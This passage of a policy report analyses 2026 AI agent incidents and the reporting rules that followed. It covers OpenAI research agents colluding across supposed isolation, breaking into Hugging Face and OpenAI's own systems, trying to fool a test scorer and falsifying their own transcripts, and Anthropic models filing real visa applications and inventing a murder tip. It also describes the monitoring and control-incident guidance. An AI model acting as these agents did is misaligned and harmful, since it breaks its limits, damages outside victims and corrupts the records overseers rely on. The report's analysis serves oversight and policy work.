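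OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions step by step, but had not connected them with Hugging Face. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later a security alert led it to investigate its agents. After attacking Hugging Face, the agents had broken into OpenAI's own research systems, and the monitoring tool had detected that break-in, not the earlier attack.

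OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because it knew an attacker had taken them. It also recognised the outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. Until then, OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but had not identified a victim, and Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it. A small firm with no security team might never have provided the information that linked the two investigations.

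OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July and said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed nothing until after the FBI had been notified, which fits OpenAI's own dates.

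Both companies contained the incident themselves. Hugging Face fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt its compromised machines and replaced its credentials. On 20 July OpenAI began blocking ExploitGym altogether, and it removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it had reported that every workload using the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version that was still running. If OpenAI needed nine days to find every running copy, an outside authority ordering a halt would have had to take the company's word that the halt was complete.

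### What public authorities did

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible. What law enforcement did next is not public. The FBI declined to comment to The National (2026), which reported on 23 July that it was unclear whether anyone had notified the White House or the federal cybersecurity agencies. In its account of its first response, OpenAI mentions Hugging Face, outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and the maker of the software its agents had exploited.

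DW reports that in June President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before their public release, and that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But a review prompted by a planned release would not have covered the model that did most of the damage in July, which was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman to request a briefing. The letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), was not a subpoena. Its footnotes cite only OpenAI's web page and press articles, so the subcommittee apparently knew little beyond what was already public.

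Other officials used or considered stronger powers. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to headlines collected in PULSE's *Attacked by A.I. Agents, This Start-Up Embarked on a Crusade* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* reports that in September Senator Josh Hawley opened a Senate inquiry into the company over the breach. Both inquiries could establish who was at fault, but they began after the emergency was over and so could not have helped Hugging Face find its attacker.

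Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the attack with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of hand, and suggested that a Chinese company's model doing the same would have caused an international crisis. However, liability under the act depends largely on intentional access, and OpenAI calls its agents' actions unintended. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's Delangue says he strongly believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

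The Australian Signals Directorate, which later handled the Medicare breach, published a notice on 24 July, just three days after OpenAI's admission. It sensibly advised giving agents as few permissions as possible, logging what they do, and keeping a human in charge of risky steps. But its account of the attack follows OpenAI's statement closely and adds no findings (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The notice refers to "testing conducted by OpenAI" that "accessed" Hugging Face, and repeats the company's reassurance that the models were running without their normal safeguards.

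It also repeats OpenAI's explanation that the agents wanted the solutions to the test. The independent investigators later concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A company can hide the answers to stop agents from stealing them, but to stop agents from fooling the scorer it has to protect the scorer and the records it relies on. The Directorate could hardly have known the investigators' conclusion in July, when it had neither company's records. It could have told readers which statements were OpenAI's and that nobody outside the two companies had checked them. At the time, no Australian official knew that another OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare portal five weeks earlier.

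### Six days inside OpenAI

On 24 July, Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, described growing calls for OpenAI to disclose more. When Hugging Face published its detailed timeline, OpenAI's update of 28 July consisted of seven bullet points. Fortune (2026) used Hugging Face's report to describe how the agents had behaved.

The next day OpenAI reached an agreement with METR, which studies what advanced AI systems can do and how they behave. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research. They set out their terms and findings in a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

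OpenAI first allowed the investigators two days. After they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for a total of six days. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they had about 1,300, covering nearly every agent that had used the main message board. The extra visits led them to revise and expand their report substantially.

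The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the main model, which OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using too. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits to analyse the records with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had to switch off that model's cyber safeguards for the investigators, which removed the obstacle Hugging Face had met.

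OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators kept the right to describe the terms of their work and to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They said it had removed nothing of that kind except where the report noted it.

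Their main finding was that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the transcripts, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

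The investigators also found that the agents had falsified parts of their own records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained entries that did not match what the agent had done. The falsifications they found were small and obvious trials, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. An authority that relies on a developer's logs may therefore receive false records even when the company hands over everything it has in good faith.

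The volume of material created other uncertainties. The three investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not read them all, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents. These agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

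The agreed scope excluded some important questions. The investigators did not examine how far the agents had penetrated the systems they attacked, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well it handled the incident, or whether its planned fixes would work. They did not confirm the claims in OpenAI's technical report, which they had not seen before publication. They also did not examine whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern, which mattered a good deal to Australia.

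### Private investigators as the state's experts

There is a strong case for relying on outside investigators for their skill and speed. They began eight days after OpenAI's admission and published four weeks later. They corrected the accepted account of the agents' motive and gave every government a free, detailed description of the attack. Few governments had people who could have done this. The computing credits alone were worth about 4 per cent of CAISI's annual budget.

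Consent also had advantages. OpenAI's researchers spoke freely and the company kept supplying more data, which it might not have done if its lawyers had been preparing for a prosecution. But the investigators depended on that goodwill. They wrote that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had influenced their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this, because the inspector would not need an invitation.

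According to The Decoder, METR had said that a full investigation would look for the cause of the behaviour in the model's training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. The actual investigation lasted six days and covered a narrower set of questions. It produced an impressive account of what the agents did, but the state still had no independent answer to why OpenAI let the run continue on 27 June or whether anyone else had been attacked.

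A government could have asked those questions itself and used legal powers to get the answers, while METR explained the transcripts. These roles are reasonably compatible, provided the government does not mistake the investigators' agreed questions for its own. Timing is a harder problem. METR arrived 16 days after Hugging Face was free of the agents, so its investigators could explain the emergency but played no part in ending it.

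### Evaluators who are already there

Outside evaluators who work permanently inside a developer might arrive soon enough. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed this in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

An embedded evaluator who had seen the alert of 27 June could have questioned the decision to let the run continue. One who knew the agents' habits might have recognised them in Hugging Face's description on 16 July and suggested searching OpenAI's own transcripts, four days before the companies made the connection. Evaluators could also check promises that METR had no mandate to examine. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. An outside evaluator with continuing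 access could test whether it detects future incidents.

To be useful in an incident, embedded evaluators need to see alerts as they arrive and have access to research models that the company does not intend to sell. Working on site would not be enough. OpenAI's own staff had seen the agents' messages in May, but the people in charge of the July response did not understand what the messages meant. An evaluator assigned to test finished models might know even less about a security alert in a training run.

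Evaluators also need permission to contact someone outside the company. If the company must approve what they disclose, as OpenAI did with METR's report, the government won't hear of an incident until the company allows it. The developer could also end the arrangement after an unwelcome disclosure, since the pledges are voluntary. A legal duty to host evaluators, as Australia's parliamentary committee recommended, would make it harder for the developer to dismiss them.

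In the autumn, governments still clearly needed people outside the developers to alert them to incidents. When a federal task force discussed reporting standards in November, CNA noted that OpenAI and other developers had disclosed further breakouts by their agents, often weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers had found them. Anthropic and OpenAI could make their pledges more useful to governments by giving embedded evaluators a duty officer's phone number and a written right to call it without asking first.

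## Reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union

In Australia, OpenAI and Anthropic could decide whether to report a breach, but several legislatures elsewhere had already begun to require reporting. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's applies from 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI, imposes a similar duty, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against frontier developers since 2 August 2026.

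Before these laws, governments relied on promises from developers. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to work towards sharing information with governments about safety risks and attempts to get round safeguards. The agreement set no deadline and named no office to contact. Some companies later made more specific promises, but mostly about capabilities. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it aimed to inform authorities if a model reached a capability level that posed a serious unmitigated risk to the public. Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy promised to tell the US government when a model needed more than the company's basic protections. A developer could keep these promises without telling any government about a break-in by one of its AI agents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually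 called SB 53, includes a finding that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

### What a developer has to report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authority, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
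- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same four forms.

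This is a high threshold. If a thief copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under the first form until somebody was hurt, even though it would already have lost most of its control over the model. The Medicare breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack is a harder case because the agents falsified some of their own records in a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could argue that a few small falsifications did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, and if it decides not to report, the state may never learn that the incident might have been reportable.

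The European definition is much wider. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an unofficial copy of part of the AI Act, defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to the death of even one person, serious harm to even one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

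Cyberattacks are not on that list. Still, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which explains how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act, sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Because the Code takes its definition of a serious incident from the Act, a developer could argue that a breach that causes none of the listed harms is not reportable. The natural reply is that the deadline would serve no purpose if such breaches never had to be reported.

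Neither system requires a developer to report an ordinary near miss. The Code comes closest, by requiring reports on serious incidents to include related patterns, such as data on near misses. The laws may also differ over models that a company uses only internally. The American reporting duties plainly cover internal use, since the forms include a question about it. It is less clear whether the European duty covers a research prototype that the company never intends to sell in Europe.

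### When the clock starts

| Law | Usual deadline | What starts the clock | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
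| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | The developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

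All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than the office that receives ordinary reports.

In Europe, the Act requires only that developers report incidents "without undue delay", while the Code sets deadlines that depend on the harm. Developers that follow the Code have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the remaining harms. They may choose another way to comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 73 of the Act sets separate deadlines of two, ten and 15 days for high-risk AI systems. In draft guidance, the European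 Commission (2025) treats that duty as distinct from the one on frontier developers.

A hypothetical case shows how much the starting point matters. On 1 March 2027, an agent in an American company's training run breaks into a French hospital's network and alters medication records. A patient receives the wrong dose and is injured. The hospital corrects the records and expels the intruder without identifying it. The company sells the same model in New York and Europe.

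On 1 April, while searching old runs, the company's staff find good evidence that the agent was in the hospital's network. They learn about the patient on 5 April. On 12 April an internal inquiry concludes that the agent caused the injury.

The European reporting period starts on 1 April, when the company has reason to suspect that its model was involved in a serious breach, and ends on 6 April. New York's starts on 5 April, because an injury is what makes this loss of control reportable, and ends on 8 April. California allows 15 days from discovery, so the deadline is 20 April if the company counts 5 April as the day of discovery, or 27 April if it can argue that it discovered the incident only when its inquiry ended. Even if the company meets every deadline, the authorities would hear of the attack between 36 and 57 days after it happened. None of these provisions requires the company to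 tell the hospital.

If the reporting periods had started with the attack, the deadlines would have fallen on 4 March in New York, 6 March in Europe and 16 March in California, all before the company knew anything. This rule would give developers a strong reason to watch their agents closely. It would also put a company in breach as soon as it found an old incident, giving it a reason to keep quiet about the incident or not to look. New York's reasonable-belief test seems a better compromise, since a company cannot delay the deadline by prolonging its inquiry.

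Developers that notice fewer incidents still have an advantage when the reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* partly addresses this by requiring developers to look for incidents, including in police and media reports, and to make it easy for users and other outsiders to report them. Hugging Face's public disclosure of 16 July is the sort of report a developer would have to review.

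### What the recipients can do

California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the state's response to wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. It has duty officers and contacts in hospitals and local government, and it hosts the state's cybersecurity centre. It has much less experience with frontier models, and SB 53 gives it little help. A developer's incident report has to contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A duty officer could start making calls with this information but could not judge from it whether the model was still dangerous. The act allows the developer to amend the report if it learns more, but does not require it to. The act also does not let the office demand logs, test the model or order a halt.

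The office must review the reports it receives, and it may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The law does not list foreign governments among the recipients. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials could at least learn from these summaries what a company was worried about before something went wrong.

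New York assigned incident reporting to its financial regulator, which supervises banks and insurers and already takes their reports of cyberattacks. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, the act gives a new office within the regulator power to make rules. The office could use that power to require information after the first report, which would fill one of the gaps in California's law. Large developers pay the office's costs, which gives it a source of money to hire specialists. They must also name three people whom officials can contact, but the act does not require any of them to be reachable at night in an emergency.

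The California Legislature described the purpose of reporting as helping the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". The New York State Senate used nearly the same sentence but wrote only "monitor effectively". The New York wording may describe both laws more accurately, since neither gives the government body that receives the reports new powers to respond.

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, can do more to understand a report. The first report must cover the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, what the developer has done, and any steps it recommends to the authorities. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days after that. The Commission can also demand information, obtain access to the model and, as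 a last resort, order its recall. But the AI Office is not an emergency service, so someone in a national government would still have to warn the hospitals. Four weeks between updates is also far too long while agents are still active.

### The European scientific panel

The AI Act also gives the AI Office a scientific panel of experts, whom the Commission selects for their technical knowledge and independence from AI developers. If the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The AI Office can then investigate the model, and the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate it. If the panel needs information from a developer, it can ask the Commission to demand it.

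Like an advisory council, the panel can advise officials but not give orders. Its route to action is more formal than a council's, because its alert can lead directly to the use of legal powers. Because the panel is independent, officials can also more safely ask it whether a developer's account is true. A council member from that company would have a conflict of interest.

A panel of AI scientists cannot explain how a hospital's medication system works or pass a warning to every water company. The EU also has a separate advisory forum, with members from industry, civil society and research, that is closer in membership to an advisory council. However, the forum advises on policy and standards, and the Act gives it no role during incidents. A government that wanted one council to do the work of both bodies would need to keep members with ties to the developer out of some discussions. The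 panel's usefulness in an emergency also depends on how fast its members can meet and how much information they can get. The Act lets them raise an alarm but does not give them a live view of a developer's systems.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois chose independent audits as another way to obtain expertise the state lacks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first American law to require them of large AI developers. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer has followed the act and its own published safety framework. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

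California and New York also considered requiring outside reviews, but both dropped the requirement before their bills became law. A bill analysis from the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists third-party review of safety plans among the main requirements of the original RAISE Act bill. Illinois has given the industry two years less than California's draft did, so good auditors may be scarce at first.

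The audit is relevant to incidents because a developer's framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to them. An auditor could ask what happened to earlier alerts, such as those that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack. The auditor is entitled to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read it on site and not copy it.

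Little of this knowledge reaches the state. The developer redacts the report before sending it to the emergency agency and the Attorney General, and if they ask for more, they still receive a version with the redactions the act allows. The audit is also annual, so it will seldom coincide with an emergency. In a crisis, the most useful part of the report may be the required list of people who carried out the audit, since they would be among the few outsiders who knew the company's procedures. Illinois would have to settle beforehand whether their confidentiality agreements let them talk to the emergency agency, because the act does not say so.

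### Confidentiality and penalties

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. This should reassure companies worried about publicity, and it keeps details of unrepaired flaws from attackers. But the acts provide no limited-use protection, so they do not stop the state from using a report against the company that sent it. In Illinois the report goes straight to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for the act's penalties. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission holds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives developers some reassurance but does not make them immune.

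The American penalties are low. An analysis by the California Legislature records that amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined, so the maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of their revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under the act for ignoring it. A large company may well report anyway to protect its reputation and its relations with officials, but a possible $1 million fine is unlikely to deter one that wants to hide an incident.

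The laws also differ in how they preserve evidence. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that Article 73 forbids providers of high-risk systems to alter a system in ways that could affect a later investigation of the causes before they have informed the authorities. The Code's reporting rules for frontier developers have no equivalent restriction. They require developers to keep documentation of an incident for five years, but do not stop them from retraining the model during that time.

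### Whether notice is enough

One argument against relying on these laws is the Frontier Model Forum's warning that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond. Preparing the report also takes up the time of the people trying to stop the incident. A legislature might then believe that it has dealt with AI emergencies when it has mainly required developers to file reports.

Defenders of reporting reply that no government can respond to an incident it has not heard about. The Medicare breach supports their argument, since Services Australia could repair the flaw itself once it knew. OpenAI had the breach on record by 12 August, so a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before the email arrived. Much of a response consists of repairs and warnings that ordinary security teams and public agencies can handle, and an early report helps them greatly with those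 tasks even if nobody in government can examine the model.

But this supports reporting in general more than it supports the current American laws. The RAISE Act would not have counted the Medicare breach as an incident, and any report under it would have gone to New York. For most incidents, the state laws require a report only after an injury or an enormous loss, when the best chance to warn others may have passed. Australia's planned duty could do better if parliament requires developers to report when an agent enters someone else's system, and to tell the system's owner as well as the government.

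## The American task force and federal incident guidance, autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the federal government had no equivalent of these state laws, and President Trump preferred voluntary commitments to new rules. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), he ordered federal agencies the same day to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. An "SI agent" in a federal document is therefore an ordinary AI agent.

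On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials. Within a week it had its first case, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent visa applications to the State Department and a false murder tip to the police.

### The task force and its mandate

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

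Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are not among the task force's leaders. In April, both questioned technology executives about the security of their models, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places specialists in government. The Treasury still shares responsibility with two security agencies for the secure release of frontier models under the executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

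The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do about them. It must also review how agencies learn of breaches, hacks and other failures, and suggest how the government could use its existing powers to respond better. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes Trump's instruction that the task force coordinate the government's contact with consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

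The 120 days end on 1 February 2027 if they started with Trump's announcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts instead from 15 October, when the task force held its first formal meeting and adopted its charter, which gives 12 February. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the charter established the group for only 120 days. Unless Trump extends it, the task force may end at about the time it recommends how to handle the next incident.

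### The visa applications and the police tip

In July Anthropic began searching records of its earlier tests, first for cyber incidents and later for milder cases in which a model had used real websites in ways nobody intended. In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

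On 18 July another Anthropic model came across a website asking for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It invented a sighting near the scene and submitted it, but a spam filter caught the message before detectives saw it. Anthropic later said the model seemed to have been producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone. According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), the company found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police criticised the delay.

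Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October. The next day the task force gave Axios a statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force's leaders wrote that "this notification and remediation process is not optional" and called it a national security obligation. They expected AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, TVN24's Polish account of the Axios report, says they also expected full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement.

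Immediate notification would have saved the Philadelphia police nine days at most, because Anthropic did not know about the tip for the other 72. OpenAI, similarly, apparently did not know about the Medicare breach for its first 54 days. The task force had also issued its warning to a company that had just come forward without any evident federal duty to do so. Other developers could conclude that they will be publicly reprimanded if they disclose an incident, although a company that kept quiet and was caught later would presumably fare worse.

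### What legal force the demand has

The demand appears to have no legal force of its own. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement. The task force had not yet adopted its charter when it made the demand, and at its first meeting it did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that on 17 October Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that the demand had not already created a duty to report.

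Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so it might bring a case against a company that publicly promises to report incidents and then conceals one. The Justice Department would have the same difficulty as after the Hugging Face attack, because liability for hacking depends largely on intent. Some companies are also legally required to report cyberattacks, but an agent filling in a public form may not count as one.

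Developers may still obey, because they want to stay on good terms with an administration that could regulate them and has so far chosen not to. Clayton said the task force had told Anthropic to help the organisations affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. This is the closest the task force is known to have come to directing a response, though Anthropic had already said the activity had stopped.

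### Who would handle an incident

The task force's mandate is to coordinate, review and recommend. At its first meeting it set up three committees. Michael heads the one on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, oversee the accord. The task force also commissioned a risk study from the President's science advisers, to cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

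None of the four leaders runs the agencies that would do most of the practical work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks, and the FBI investigates intrusions. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects classified networks, has some of the government's best cyber specialists. CAISSI, the testing centre within NIST, has the most expertise in how frontier models behave. As head of the intelligence community, Clayton has some influence over the NSA, but CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and CAISSI to the Commerce Department.

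| Body | Part in an AI incident | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates policy, presses developers to act, designs a reporting process | Temporary, with no known power to compel a report |
| CISA | Defends civilian agencies, advises infrastructure operators, receives legally required cyber reports | Lost about a third of its staff in the year to June 2026 |
| FBI | Investigates intrusions | Needs a suspected crime |
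| CAISSI | Tests models, receives voluntary reports about agents | Small budget, access by agreement |
| NSA | Assesses models' cyber capabilities, receives the same voluntary reports | Does much of its work in secret |
| FTC and Justice Department | Penalise wrongdoing | Act mainly after the event |

The roles overlap. Suppose a developer discovers that one of its agents is inside a federal agency's website. The developer should warn the agency that owns the site. It may also have to report to CISA, and it will probably want to call the FBI. In its guidance, the government also asks the developer to tell CAISSI and the NSA, and the task force expects immediate disclosure. A large company can make all these calls, but each recipient may then assume that another is in charge. The government already has a coordination group for major cyberattacks, drawn from the agencies that respond to them,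 and it could use the same arrangement for AI incidents.

Michael's committee could reduce the confusion by naming one duty office to pass each report to the others. The White House asked him to develop ways for developers to give early warnings and standardised notifications of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards). According to CNA, he told the task force on 12 November that he was making progress on national reporting standards.

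Critics object to putting the NSA and a Pentagon official at the centre of the system. According to Horizon, OpenAI and others argued in June that a civilian agency should evaluate frontier models. The intelligence agencies know more about foreign attackers and can handle secret evidence. But a hospital or foreign government whose systems were damaged by an American AI agent will want to know what happened, and CAISSI could tell them more easily.

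### How the October practices define an incident

On 16 October, the day after the task force's first meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued a set of ten voluntary practices under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. Work on it had begun well before the task force existed. According to ExecutiveGov, the document draws on NIST's May workshop, CAISSI's experience of testing models securely, and comments from members of a NIST consortium's working group on agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards.

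The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules, controls or security measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. Such an event counts as an incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

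In a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. An event can be both, as when the agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked somebody else's system and also went beyond the limits of their test. The visa applications were probably only a control incident, since the model used a form open to anyone. The agencies' other examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders, so the false murder tip would fit if the developer considered it significant.

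The federal definition of an incident is much wider than California's. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The attack easily fits the federal definition, but the federal guidance only asks developers to report the incidents it covers, so in effect American developers have a legal duty to report very few.

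The word "uninstructed" makes some incidents hard to classify. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat the agent as instructed, so the attack is not primarily a control incident. This separates hijacked agents from agents that misbehave unprompted, because the two problems need different fixes. But the victim sees the same damage in both cases, and the developer's logs may be the only way to tell them apart. A developer should therefore report an incident before settling its category.

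### Readiness and severity

The practices fall into five phases: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The lawyer Frances M. Green describes them in detail in a commentary in the National Law Review. The technical advice for the first phases is to give agents as little access as possible, expect them to find mistakes in their confinement, and monitor them with tools they cannot alter.

The organisational advice matters more to a government. The agencies ask developers to assess the risk before a training run or test, and to start or resume it only when senior leaders are satisfied. They also ask for drills, independent auditors to examine the controls and monitoring, and channels for outsiders to report problems. A proper channel would have helped Hugging Face if it had known whom to suspect.

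Severity scoring means grading an event on an agreed scale, so that staff on duty know whom to call and whether to stop the run. OpenAI's on-call team had to make those decisions about the alert of 27 June, before the Hugging Face attack. If the company's scale had ranked communication between supposedly isolated agents near the top, the alert would have gone to someone more senior. Federal officials would benefit from the scores too, provided developers use a common scale, because otherwise officials can't tell whether one company's level three is worse than another's.

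During the response, the agencies want investigators to use humans and models from a different family than the one under investigation to check key facts. METR's team did not have that separation when it read the Hugging Face transcripts. The agencies also ask the developer to look for similar agents that may have taken part or escaped their limits in the same way. OpenAI took nine days to finish this search.

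### Recovery and notification

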